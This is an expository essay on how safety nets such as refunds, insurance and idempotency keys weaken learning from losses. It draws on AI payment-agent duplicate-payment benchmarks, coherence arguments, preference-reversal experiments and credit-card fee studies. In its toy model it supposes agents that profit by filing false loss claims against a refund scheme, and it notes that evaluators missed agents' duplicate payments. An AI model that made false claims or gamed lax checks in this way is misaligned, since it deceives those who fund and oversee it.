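# Relaxed selection and moral hazard when safety nets shield agents from their own mistakes

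## The question, the terms and a simple model

A safety net is any rule or contract that prevents, reverses, spreads or shifts the loss from an agent's mistake. Examples are insurance policies, shop refunds, government guarantees of bank deposits and software that blocks forbidden actions. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists worry that safety nets create moral hazard, which means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else will bear part of the loss. Biologists have a related idea, relaxed selection, which is the weakening or removal of a pressure that had kept a trait in a population. Writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence claim that losses push agents toward consistent choices. If they are right, a net that absorbs losses should weaken that push. It might also redirect the push toward edge exploitation, which means profiting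 from the net's limits, definitions or claims process.

### One order, two payments

AI agents are programs built on language models that can carry out actions such as payments, and one of their mistakes illustrates the problem on a small scale. In a test from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the server returned the same error it returns when a payment has failed. Two runs differed only in whether the agent checked before retrying. In one, it read its list of payments, found the $200 there and went on to the other seven people. In the other, it sent the payments again, starting with Alex, who then had $400. That emptied the account, and the agent paid the last coworker from the user's card.

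Orders go wrong in the same way. In a case from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a $15.50 checkout correctly, then repeated the whole checkout when the user pressed it for more details, creating two transactions for one order. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 175 of 960 payment runs failed, and 55 of those, under 6% of all runs, failed mainly through duplicate payment. Seven of the 12 agent configurations paid again for data they had already bought. The tasks included deliberate seller traps, so these figures don't show how often duplicate payments happen in ordinary shopping.

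Now suppose a shop is in Alex's place and refunds the second $200. The user has the money back, and the shop, which had no claim to it, has lost only the cost of handling. The agent neither gains nor loses from the refund, since the $200 was never its own. Human shoppers usually pay for their own mistakes, whereas another party pays for an AI agent's. The loss-bearer is the party that finally pays for a mistake, and the provider is the company that trains, hosts and updates the agent. The provider is best placed to make the agent check next time, and it can do so for a whole fleet at once. A fleet is many copies of one agent that run for different users and update together. But the refund removes the user's main reason to complain to the provider.

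Losses change behaviour in three ways. The agent may learn from the loss, its designer may revise it, or customers or capital may leave it, so that it handles less business whether or not it has learned anything. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, gives a very similar list in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021): self-reform, pressure on whatever process produces the agent, and competition from better rivals. Economists use the term market discipline when losses or departing customers correct behaviour.

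A refund weakens the customers' route most directly, but the designer's route can easily fail even without one. The automatic evaluator in the coworkers test missed the duplicate because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200. In the checkout case, the agent passed the checks on its actions, their order and the wording of its reply, and only a comparison of final account balances revealed the second run. A developer who trained on scores from the weaker checks would have had no reason to change anything.

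Safety nets differ in how much loss they leave and who bears it. Some prevent the loss, as an idempotency key does by labelling a request so that a server can recognise a repeat and act only once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 attached such a key to a social media post, and retrying without checking whether the first attempt had worked did no harm. In another run, the same model checked the site after a timeout and posted again, but the delayed original also arrived, 90 seconds in. Care by the agent therefore can't fully replace the key. Keys also leave gaps when they are optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout protocol in which one interface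 requires the key and another doesn't, and in the formal model a repeated request without the key can repeat both the payment and the order.

A refund reverses a loss and leaves a record. Insurance spreads the loss over everyone who pays premiums, and premiums rise for the careless only if the insurer can identify them. A guarantee or a liability rule shifts the whole loss to someone else, such as a government, bank or merchant, who then has a strong reason to demand more care but may lack the means to enforce it. Prevention is unusual because nobody learns from a perfectly blocked mistake unless somebody reads the log of blocked requests.

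### Moral hazard and relaxed selection

Moral hazard arises before a loss because an insured person bears all the costs of avoiding an accident but receives only some of the benefits, and therefore does too little to avoid it (Parra and Winter, 2023, *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*). It also arises after a loss, when a patient uses more medical care because the insurer pays for most of it. A complete contract would remove the problem by specifying the right level of care in every circumstance, but no car insurance policy can specify how attentively the customer drives. Parra and Winter extend the idea to any incomplete contract under which one party's later decisions impose costs on another. Older usage is narrower. Tom Baker, cited in *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards*, confines the economic sense to insurance that reduces incentives to prevent a loss or limit its cost.

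In these accounts, someone has to expect the protection, but it need not be the agent that makes the mistake. A user who knows that the card company reverses bad charges may give an AI agent a larger budget, and a provider who knows this may spend less on testing for duplicates. In both cases, the agent itself may have no information about refunds.

Relaxed selection does not require agents to expect protection or decide to change. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) apply the term to cases where an environmental change weakens or removes a source of selection that used to maintain a trait, as darkness does for the eyesight of cave animals. They represent selection as a sum of arrows of different lengths and directions, from which the change subtracts one. They stress that the removal alone gives no clear prediction, because the outcome depends on the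 remaining arrows. The trait may persist if it has a second use, but if it has none and maintaining it reduces fitness, selection now acts against it.

*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* distinguishes relaxed from reversed selection. Under relaxed selection, a useless but harmless trait can last for a very long time, eroding slowly as mutations accumulate, while under reversed selection the trait has become harmful and tends to disappear faster. The same distinction applies to an agent that checks an account before retrying a payment. If a developer picks among versions of the agent by success and speed, and refunds keep duplicate payments from affecting the success score, selection works against checking because versions that skip this extra step finish sooner. But reading an account's state before acting is also useful in many tasks that no refund covers,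 and those tasks may be enough to preserve the habit.

One way to tell the two mechanisms apart is to announce or conceal the protection. Moral hazard occurs only when agents know about the protection, while relaxed selection occurs whether or not they know, at the pace of copying, replacement or retraining. The mechanisms also differ when the protection ends. A shopper who grew careless because of refunds can start checking receipts again the day the refunds stop, but a population that has lost the trait can't simply resume using it.

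### Does competition produce coherence?

An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs are consistent enough to be described as maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average value when each outcome is weighted by its probability. The standard illustration of incoherence is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off for certain. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) uses fruit as an example. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays a cent to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It has an apple again but is three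 cents poorer, and its preferences allow it to repeat the cycle. A Dutch book is the equivalent for beliefs, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a recent and cautious version of the argument from there to competition. Laid out in full, it needs four premises:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that leave it worse off for certain.
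2. Such trades actually come up, by accident or because somebody offers them.
3. The losses change the agent, or shift resources from it to agents that avoid them.
4. An agent that avoids all such losses chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

If all four conditions hold, most of the agents that survive competition should eventually be coherent. Levine claims only that competition "may" select for such agents.

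The fruit example supports the first premise, at least for circular preferences. Whether anyone offers the agent such trades depends on which other agents are around. *Agency and Coherence*, an openly speculative essay, imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes. In a lifeless environment, they fall only into traps that arise by chance. Once some coherent agents exist, those agents seek out the incoherent ones to exploit them. The essay adds that most machine learning models train alone and so face weaker pressure of this kind. A commenter fairly points out that an agent that errs occasionally but works slightly faster can beat a flawless one over short sequences of steps, so consistency is an advantage only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, such as lower speed. Both premises can also be checked against data, because economists have tried money pumps on people in laboratory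 markets and researchers have measured inconsistent choices in language models.

Safety nets are relevant to the third premise, that losses lead the agent to change. AI Impacts lists four conditions for this to happen without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is hard if it is a logical relation among preferences that the agent cannot inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. The possibility of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, rather than to conclude that losing money is fine because each swap was fine. Finally, the agent must be able to change its own preferences. Similar conditions may apply to an outsider with power over the agent, such as its creators.

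A refund makes a mistake less likely to lead to a loss, but it can also make the mistake harder to detect, because a missing cent is often the only sign that something is wrong. In the fruit example, suppose the exchange refunds every cent the agent loses on circular trades. The agent now goes round indefinitely at no cost and has no reason to stop. The pump still works, but the exchange now pays the three cents that the other trader collects each lap. A clever trader would then seek out agents with circular preferences, or create fake ones.

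Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is without a safety net. Grace observes that it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and she treats it as one incentive among others.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the fourth premise. Writers on AI often assert that there are theorems by which any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies worse than others open to it. Thornley's objection is that no such theorem exists. The result most often cited, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If those preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of common components, then there is a function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

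Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

with the sums running over all outcomes ω. Nothing in it mentions exploitation or loss. It starts from the axioms, and the question is why competition should enforce them.

Completeness is the doubtful axiom. It requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to one option makes it prefer that option. But an agent may instead have a gap between A and B, with no preference between them even after a dollar is added to A. Suppose it also has a gap between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might then fall into a money pump, trading A for B and then B for A−, and end up with less than it began with. Its preferences never force it to make both trades, though. It can follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule and never choose an option that it likes strictly less than one it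 has already turned down. On Thornley's account, an agent that can foresee its options and follows this rule escapes every pump of this kind without becoming a maximiser.

The main reply is *Why Not Subagents?* by John Wentworth and David Lorell, which models the agent as two people sharing a pizza. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. A swap goes ahead only if both agree, so the pair's preferences have gaps. John blocks trading mushroom for anchovy, David blocks trading anchovy for pepperoni, and they can stay stuck on mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni. Before trading starts, they sign a contract under which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. They choose the two probabilities so that they expect to end with anchovy as often as before, but some of the mushroom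 outcomes become pepperoni outcomes. Both gain, so gaps of this kind are unstable in any system that can bind or redesign itself.

*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its argument is not rigorous, and the argument assumes that both partners have the same beliefs about which trades will come. It also acknowledges an awkward feature of the setup, which is that the partners ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign their contract. Thornley objects in the comments that an agent with a model of future trades can apply his rule to the lotteries it faces, so it doesn't need to fill the gaps in its preferences. The incentive to fill them therefore arises only when a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent, and that designer could leave the gaps in. Wentworth replies that the rule looks so good on small decision trees, but real environments offer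 far more trades.

Thornley seems right about the theorems. Sure losses give an agent reason to drop circular preferences, but the step to full expected utility maximisation needs further assumptions about foresight and design. A question about safety nets needs only the weaker claim that losses discourage the habits that cause them. Paying twice for one order is such a habit. The agent that paid Alex again had a false belief, which one look at the account would have corrected, rather than flawed preferences.

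### A toy model

Some arithmetic shows how a net can weaken one incentive while it strengthens another. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from data. Careless agents lose 200 a year to mistakes such as duplicate payments. Care prevents all of these losses and costs 30. A safety net refunds a share p of every loss, so a careless agent bears 200(1 − p), and care pays as long as

200(1 − p) > 30, which means p < 0.85.

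The same net accepts claims it cannot fully verify. An agent can invent losses worth 120, on which the net also pays the share p, and inventing them costs 60 in effort and risk. False claims pay when

120p > 60, which means p > 0.5.

| Share refunded (p) | Yearly gain from care | Yearly gain from false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | −60 |
| 0.25 | 120 | −30 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 24 |
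| 0.85 | 0 | 42 |
| 1 | −30 | 60 |

Between 0.5 and 0.85, an agent gains from both taking care and making false claims. If it responds to those incentives, it will be careful with its own money but dishonest toward the safety net, and anyone who looked only at its error rate would think the net harmless. Above 0.85, the agent no longer gains from taking care but continues to make false claims.

Let L be the loss, c the cost of care, V the value of a false claim and k the cost of making it. Care is worthwhile below p = 1 − c/L and false claims are worthwhile above p = k/V, so the two ranges overlap only if c/L + k/V is less than 1. With the figures above, the sum is 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65. If better verification raised the cost of a false claim from 60 to 110, false claims would be worthwhile only above about 0.92. Between 0.85 and 0.92, the agent would then neither take care nor make false claims,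 and the pressure would stop. In this model, whether a net stops the pressure or redirects it depends on how expensive cheating is relative to care.

The same arithmetic applies whether or not agents calculate it. Under moral hazard, an agent learns p and picks the better course. Under selection, no agent needs to know about the refund. At p = 0.9, careless agents bear 20 a year and careful ones spend 30, so the careless keep 10 more and gradually take over. Meanwhile, the net pays 180 for every careless agent to cover losses that 30 spent on care would have prevented. It would gain by paying for the care itself if it could verify that the care was taken.

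In the model, one agent takes the care, suffers the loss and collects the refund, but the double payment showed that these roles can fall to different parties. When an AI agent shops for a user, the provider may bear the 30 as extra computing and testing, while the user or the shop bears the 200. The provider then has little reason to spend the 30 even at p = 0, unless customers leave or somebody charges it for the loss.

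## Laboratory markets that punish inconsistent choices

Economists have run laboratory markets in which people who choose inconsistently lose money within minutes and don't get it back. The person who makes the mistake bears the loss and can change the behaviour, so losses should be most likely to make choices more coherent in these markets. Economists have used many of them to study preference reversal, a mismatch between what people choose and what they say the options are worth.

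Several experiments have used the same pair of bets. The safer bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average the bets pay almost the same, about $3.86 and $3.85. Offered a choice between them, many people take the safer bet. Yet many of those same people ask more for the long shot when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

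Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) first reported this pattern, in which people pick the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In their experiment with real payoffs, 32.1% of all choices showed it, according to the review by Braga (2003), *Preference Reversal*. Only 4.8% showed the opposite. Careless slips would probably split more evenly between the two. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward. If they adjust too little, they overprice the long shot most, because it needs the largest adjustment.

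Real stakes alone don't remove the pattern. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but confirmed it. When subjects chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time in a group that earned a flat $7, and 70% of the time in a group that played for real money. The experiment rewarded good outcomes, but nobody traded with the subjects to exploit their inconsistencies.

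### Money pumps in the laboratory

In a money pump, the experimenter trades against a person's inconsistent choices. Suppose someone prefers a safer bet to a long shot but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys the safer bet back for $3. They now hold no bet and have $2 less.

Berg and colleagues tried this in 1985 with two runs of six pairs each. Braga reports that subjects who went through the pump averaged 2.42 reversals in the first run and 1.60 in the second. Without the pump, the average fell only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.68. Subjects in the pump group knew from the start that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers, but they still reversed more often than the others in the first run and cut back only after losing money.

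Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a simpler design in 1990. Their 83 subjects saw one pair at a time and stated a preference and two "fair" prices. If the answers clashed, they went through the money pump and faced the same pair again until their answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to stop. Only five of these 29 reversed on the second pair and none on the third.

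The subjects who did not lose money to the pump provide a rough comparison. Of the 54 who were consistent on the first pair, 11 reversed on the second. On the third pair, one of the 40 people who had already lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had not. The numbers are small and the experimenters did not assign losses at random, but learning from losses would produce a difference in this direction.

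Braga raises a serious objection to this design. No subject played the bets, so their real preferences between them didn't matter. A subject could escape the pump by making the answers match, without forming a better view of what either bet was worth.

Later experiments partly answer this objection by changing the task after the lesson. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether people who had learned consistency under market-like discipline would stay consistent where no market could punish them. They did, even when the new choices were hypothetical and the prizes were environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing their preferences mainly by lowering their prices for the long shots. If they had only been making their answers match, they could just as easily have raised the price of the safer bet or switched their choice.

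*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes how Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren, in 2007, taught subjects about money pumps through hypothetical examples, without taking any money from them. The effects were similar to those of real money pumps. Both real and hypothetical pumping also tended to lower people's later valuations of unlikely prizes outside the preference-reversal task, where they had no other answer to be consistent with. So people can retain the lesson after the punishment stops, at least for a while, and they may not need to lose money to learn it. A safety net that returned the money but showed people exactly how they had lost it might preserve much of the learning.

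### Errors that cost nothing

Most markets have no experimenter who looks for inconsistent choices and trades on them. Loomes and colleagues asked which errors an ordinary repeated market could correct. They proposed the market discipline hypothesis, which holds that people revise only the errors that have left them worse off.

Their example is an auction in which the highest bidders buy, but at a price that a lower bid sets. The rule makes it best to bid exactly what the good is worth to you. Write v for that value, b for the bid and p for the price. A bid is a costly error only if

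b > p > v, so that the bidder buys at a loss, or

v > p ≥ b, so that the bidder misses a bargain.

In this example, a buyer values a good at 10. The last column of the table adds a safety net that refunds the buyer's whole loss on a bad purchase.

| Bid | Price | Result | Correction without a refund | Correction with a full refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | Buys and loses 2 | Bid falls | None |
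| 11.50 | 12 | Does not buy | None | None |
| 15 | 8 | Buys and gains 2, as with a bid of 10 | None | None |
| 7 | 9 | Misses a gain of 1 | Bid rises | Bid rises |
| 7 | 5 | Buys and gains 5, as with a bid of 10 | None | None |

A bidder who bids above a good's value loses money only if the price falls between the value and the bid. If the good is worth 10 and the price is 12, a bid of 15 loses 2. Cutting the bid to 11.50 stops the loss, and as long as the price stays at 12, the bidder can keep bidding 1.50 too much indefinitely without losing money.

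With a full refund, no overbid is punished. Buyers who bid too low would still lose out, because the refund does not cover missed bargains. Low bids would therefore continue to rise while high bids stayed where they were, and the price could settle above what the good is worth to the people buying it. Whoever funds the refunds pays the difference, and if that is a third party, sellers profit from the overbidding. A refund of half the loss would leave some pressure to bid lower, since the first bidder would still lose 1, but a small loss is easier to ignore.

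### Six rounds without a pump

To test the hypothesis, Loomes and colleagues recruited 175 students at the University of East Anglia and put them in 33 trading groups of five or seven. The safer bet paid £4 with probability 0.81, the long shot paid £18 with probability 0.19, and both paid nothing otherwise. Each group bought and sold each bet in separate auctions of six rounds. Everyone started the buying auctions with £9 in cash and the selling auctions with the bet.

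Students answered yes-or-no questions on a computer, such as whether they would pay £6, until the answers narrowed their price to within about 50 pence. After every round, the computer showed them the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, the students chose directly between the two bets. A random draw then picked one auction round or the final choice to carry out for real, and students earned £7.06 on average for about an hour.

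The price in every auction was the median bid or ask. In a group of five buyers, for instance, the two highest bidders bought at the third-highest bid. Earlier studies often used the second-highest bid, which creates a problem because people unsure of their own valuation tend to move toward the last price they saw. If that price is above most bids, bids rise, and if the price in a selling auction is below most asks, asks fall. The gap between buying and selling prices then narrows even though nobody has corrected an error. With a median price, bids or asks move toward the price from both sides, so the price stays where it was.

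The experiment looked at two anomalies: preference reversal, and the gap between the price people demand for a bet they own and the price they offer for one they don't. That gap should be small if each person has a settled valuation.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ask minus bid for the long shot, all students | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average ask minus bid for the safer bet, all students | £0.60 | £0.40 |
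| Average ask minus bid for the long shot, price-setters | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Average ask minus bid for the safer bet, price-setters | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Usual / opposite reversals, using selling prices | 49 / 10 | 42 / 19 |
| Usual / opposite reversals, using buying prices | 39 / 10 | 41 / 12 |

The gap shrank much as the hypothesis predicts. By the sixth round, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero among the traders whose bids or asks set the price. The gap remained across all students, which also fits the hypothesis, because someone whose bid is far from the price can be wrong without losing anything.

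The total number of preference reversals barely changed, rising from 59 to 61 with selling prices and from 49 to 53 with buying prices. The usual kind of reversal became less dominant in the selling data but not in the buying data. It also persisted among the people closest to the market price, on whom market discipline should work best. Of the 58 students whose round-six asks were near the price for both bets, 17 showed the usual reversal and five showed the opposite.

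A trader has no reason to notice this contradiction in an auction. Someone who prices the long shot at £4 and the safer bet at £3, but would choose the safer bet, learns in separate auctions whether they bought each bet, and no trade requires them to reconcile the two prices with their choice. Loomes and colleagues add a psychological explanation. Some people bid low and ask high out of a habit from haggling, and they can drop it once they understand the auction. But if people set a price by starting from the size of the prize, they can fully understand the auction and still overprice the long shot.

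The evidence is mixed. James Cox and David Grether ran repeated second-price selling auctions in 1996, with five rounds for each bet. According to Braga, among subjects playing for real money, the usual reversal fell from 75.0% of safer-bet choices to 27.8%, while the opposite reversal rose from 8.3% of long-shot choices to 33.3%. But the price in those auctions was the second-lowest ask, so drift toward it would lower inflated prices for long shots in particular, and the data did show asks following earlier prices. The later experiment is therefore the better test, but its comparison of each group's market prices with that group's majority choice covers only 33 groups, with too few reversals for a useful statistical test. The usual reversal fell from ten groups to three in the selling auctions and rose from five to eight in the buying auctions.

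### Traders outside the laboratory

Loomes and colleagues doubt that the money-pump results explain much everyday behaviour. Outside the laboratory, people seldom encounter a transparent money pump except in a confidence trick, which they guard against with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. These rules protect people with circular preferences from losses but leave their preferences inconsistent. A refund guarantee might weaken the rules, since people who expect to get their money back have less reason to ignore a strange offer. People more ordinarily learn from charges they face month after month, such as credit-card fees.

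Competition also makes money pumps rare. A trader can take $2 from an inconsistent customer on every cycle of trades only while no rival can reach the same customer. Otherwise, rivals undercut each other until the profit disappears, though the customer's preferences remain as inconsistent as before. The competitive argument for coherence assumes that exploitable trades come up, and competition weakens that assumption even without a safety net.

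John List's field studies of sportscard traders had mixed results. In 2002, he found that even professional dealers could value a set of cards less when it contained extra cards. In 2003, he found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. Experience seems to have reduced the price gap, which loses dealers trades, while the other error persisted, perhaps because buyers rarely see the larger and smaller sets side by side.

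Experienced traders may also have been more consistent before they started trading. To separate the two explanations, List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tested children aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall. Each child made 11 choices between combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips. The researchers counted a contradiction when a child ranked one combination above a second but also ranked the second above something strictly larger than the first. Some of the children had come for a sportscard show, and 66% of the observations on these young traders were fully consistent, against 34% for the other children. Since the test used snacks, any learning from trading cards must have carried over from a different market.

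The researchers then gave about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to some of the children who didn't trade. These children could sell or swap the gifts at the show, and the researchers retested whoever returned about seven months later. The children who had traded their gifts averaged 2.85 contradictions, against 3.78 for those who had received no gift and stayed out of the market. With 40 children in one group and 23 in the other, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32). List and Millimet report larger improvements when they follow the same children over time and adjust for other differences, and they conclude that markets make people more rational. The raw comparison, which is closest to a randomised trial, supports that conclusion only weakly.

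In another experiment at the mall, children bought from sellers in a bargaining market. Even when every buyer had failed the consistency test, prices and the number of trades came close to the textbook prediction after a few rounds. But the sellers took more of the gains than they did when the buyers were consistent and experienced. The inconsistent buyers' mistakes got them worse prices, which an observer looking only at the market's efficiency would have missed.

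### Selection by wealth

Losses can also limit the influence of people who never learn, by leaving them with less money to trade. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, proved that, under certain conditions, traders with inaccurate beliefs eventually lose nearly all their influence on a market.

A fair coin at even odds shows the mechanism. A bettor with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same, divides all of it between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. An accurate bettor puts half on each side and always ends up with the starting sum. A bettor who believes that heads has probability 0.6 puts 60 of every 100 on heads and 40 on tails, and so has 120 after heads and 80 after tails. One of each leaves 96. The average change in the logarithm of wealth per toss is

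½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0204.

If the two bettors start with equal wealth, then after 100 tosses with 50 heads the inaccurate bettor has 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of the accurate bettor's wealth. The inaccurate bettor can still be ahead by luck if the coin lands heads at least 56 times, which happens in about 14% of cases.

This bettor is coherent. The two probabilities add up to one, no Dutch book can exploit them, and the bets maximise expected utility given the belief. The bettor loses money because the belief about the coin is false. The theorems likewise assume that every trader already maximises expected utility, and concern only whose beliefs win. Selection by wealth is therefore evidence for pressure toward accuracy, but gives much less support to the claim that competition makes incoherent agents coherent.

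The conditions are also demanding. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible outcome, the economy's total resources must stay within bounds, and traders must be equally patient. An accurate bettor who spends 3% of their wealth each round does not get richer relative to an inaccurate one who spends 1%, because ln(0.99/0.97) is also about 0.0204. When markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can also affect who survives, and the trader with better beliefs may lose out. Most people live on wages rather than bets, so a bad bettor can add money to the account every month.

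Reimbursement weakens this kind of selection faster than one might expect. Suppose a safety net refunds a fixed share of what the inaccurate bettor loses on each toss and lets them keep all their winnings.

| Share of each loss refunded | Wealth after one head and one tail, starting from 100 | Wealth after 100 tosses with 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 13 |
| One tenth | 98.4 | 45 |
| One sixth | 100.0 | 100 |
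| One quarter | 102.0 | 269 |

Refunding a tenth of the losses cuts the decline per toss from 0.0204 to about 0.0081. Refunding a sixth stops the decline. With larger refunds, the bettor with the false belief grows richer than the accurate one at the expense of whoever funds the refunds.

An accurate bettor who learns about the refund will no longer want to stay even. If the safety net pays back a quarter of each loss, the best plan under logarithmic utility is to stake a sixth of one's wealth on either side of a coin known to be fair, because a win adds a sixth and a loss takes away only an eighth. The bettor's beliefs are still accurate, but the profit comes from the refund rule. If the refunds end, the bettor who still believes heads is more likely goes back to losing 0.0204 a toss in log wealth, starting from a larger fortune.

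## Credit-card fees and what consumers learn by paying them

Credit-card fees, like the laboratory losses, fall on the person who made the mistake, usually within a month. Loomes and colleagues suggested that ordinary people learn more from repeated charges like these than from money pumps. But the card issuer keeps the fees, so it earns more when customers keep paying late, even though it could most easily prevent late payments, for instance by sending a reminder.

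*Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) analyzed nearly four million monthly statements from about 128,000 accounts at a large US bank, covering January 2002 to December 2004. It examined three fees: $30 or $35 for paying late, the same for exceeding the credit limit, and at least $5 for withdrawing cash. These fees came to about $14 a month on new accounts and fell by about 75% over an account's first four years.

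| Fee | Accounts paying it each month when new | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Over the limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

No account was in the data for more than three years, so the four-year figures join up accounts of different ages.

To see whether paying a fee changed what people did next, the researchers took everyone who had paid one k months earlier and compared them with all accounts of the same age:

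L(k) = P(fee now, given a fee k months ago) / P(fee now).

One month after a late fee, this ratio was about 0.6, so people who had just paid a fee were 40% less likely than average to pay another, even though some people are habitually late, which should push the ratio above 1. The effect had almost vanished after a year, and at longer gaps the ratio did rise above 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect of a fee fades by 10 to 20% a month, which leaves about 28% of it after a year at the lower rate and about 7% at the higher. Fees still fall over the life of an account because people learn faster than they forget.

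The fees weren't randomly assigned, so something other than learning could explain the dip. People might stop using a card that has just charged them a fee, but customers who had paid a fee in each of the past six months were only 2% less likely to use the card the next month. Busy months might also alternate with quiet ones, but to explain the dip in late fees, the correlation between one month and the next would have to be at least as strong as −0.75, and most troubles that make people miss a bill last longer than a month. Cardholders who had just paid a late fee were also especially likely to send the next payment more than two weeks early, as if they were deliberately being careful. Agarwal and colleagues still call their results "suggestive correlations".

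Cardholders also applied little of what they learned to other types of fee. Paying one type lowered the chance of paying a different type the next month by only 4 to 10%, whereas people in the laboratory who had learned consistency in one task stayed consistent in another. High-income borrowers learned more than twice as fast as low-income borrowers, and the effect of a late fee took nearly six months to fall by half for them, compared with little more than two months for low-income borrowers.

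Some of this learning may simply be people discovering that the fee exists. Haselhuhn, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior*, separated this discovery from the experience of paying in a study of video-rental fines. Even after they controlled for new information, paying a fine made customers more likely to comply later, and a large fine had a larger effect than a small one. Both effects wore off quickly. Agarwal and colleagues report that a fine in this study cut the chance of another by 8.8% on the next visit and by 4.3% on the visit after that.

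A shop that waived the fine but explained the rule would therefore lose some of the effect. This seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that hypothetical money pumps taught people about as well as real ones, but the tasks differ. Laboratory subjects had to understand how a trick worked, while a customer who already knows when the film is due only has to remember it.

### Automatic payment

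*How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) found a similar fall in late fees in Britain but attributed it to something other than better memory. The study covered about 243,000 cards opened in 2013 and 2014 at five issuers that all let customers pay automatically from a bank account each month.

| How the customer paid | Share of cards | Monthly chance of a late fee when new | Later |
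|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically from the start | 14% | Near zero | Near zero |
| Manually, then automatically | 21% | About 18% | Near zero within months |
| Manually throughout | 64% | About 7% | About 7% |

The whole decline in late fees came from people who switched to automatic payment. Among those who paid a late fee and kept paying by hand, the chance of another stayed at 20% a month. They didn't seem short of money, since they used less of their credit limit than the switchers (48% against 59%) and repaid more each month (£260 against £185). The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because many people switch just after a late payment, which raises the switchers' starting rate. But that can't explain why the manual payers failed to improve.

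Gathergood and colleagues first presented this as evidence that consumers don't learn, until referees objected that setting up an automatic payment is itself a kind of learning. The objection seems right. An automatic payment also doesn't lose 10% of its effect each month. The US data predate widespread automatic payment there, and the people who remembered to pay then may be the kind who would now automate.

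Automatic payment is a safety net that customers set up for themselves, but it can hide the mistake of repaying too little. In about 60% of the months in which an automatic payment came first, it covered only the minimum due. A customer who stops reading the bill may then owe more interest, and the British data are consistent with this.

British rules also cap the late fee at £12, and all five issuers charged that amount. The cap removes only part of the loss, because a late payment can also lead to a higher interest rate or a lower credit limit. Since every issuer charged the same fee, the data can't show whether a larger fee would have persuaded more people to switch.

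### Protection and the capacity to decide

If people learn by suffering the consequences of their mistakes, protecting them could leave them worse at making decisions. In *Government Regulation of Irrationality*, the legal scholars Klick and Mitchell (2006) use this idea to argue generally against paternalistic rules. They hold that biases depend partly on institutions, because people learn from errors and try harder when errors hurt them. Supporters of paternalistic rules usually take biases as given and ask how to limit the damage. Klick and Mitchell warn that, apart from creating ordinary moral hazard, legal protection from an error may make people worse at the decision itself or keep them from improving. They call this "cognitive hazard", the risk that a bias will do more harm as people are insulated from its effects.

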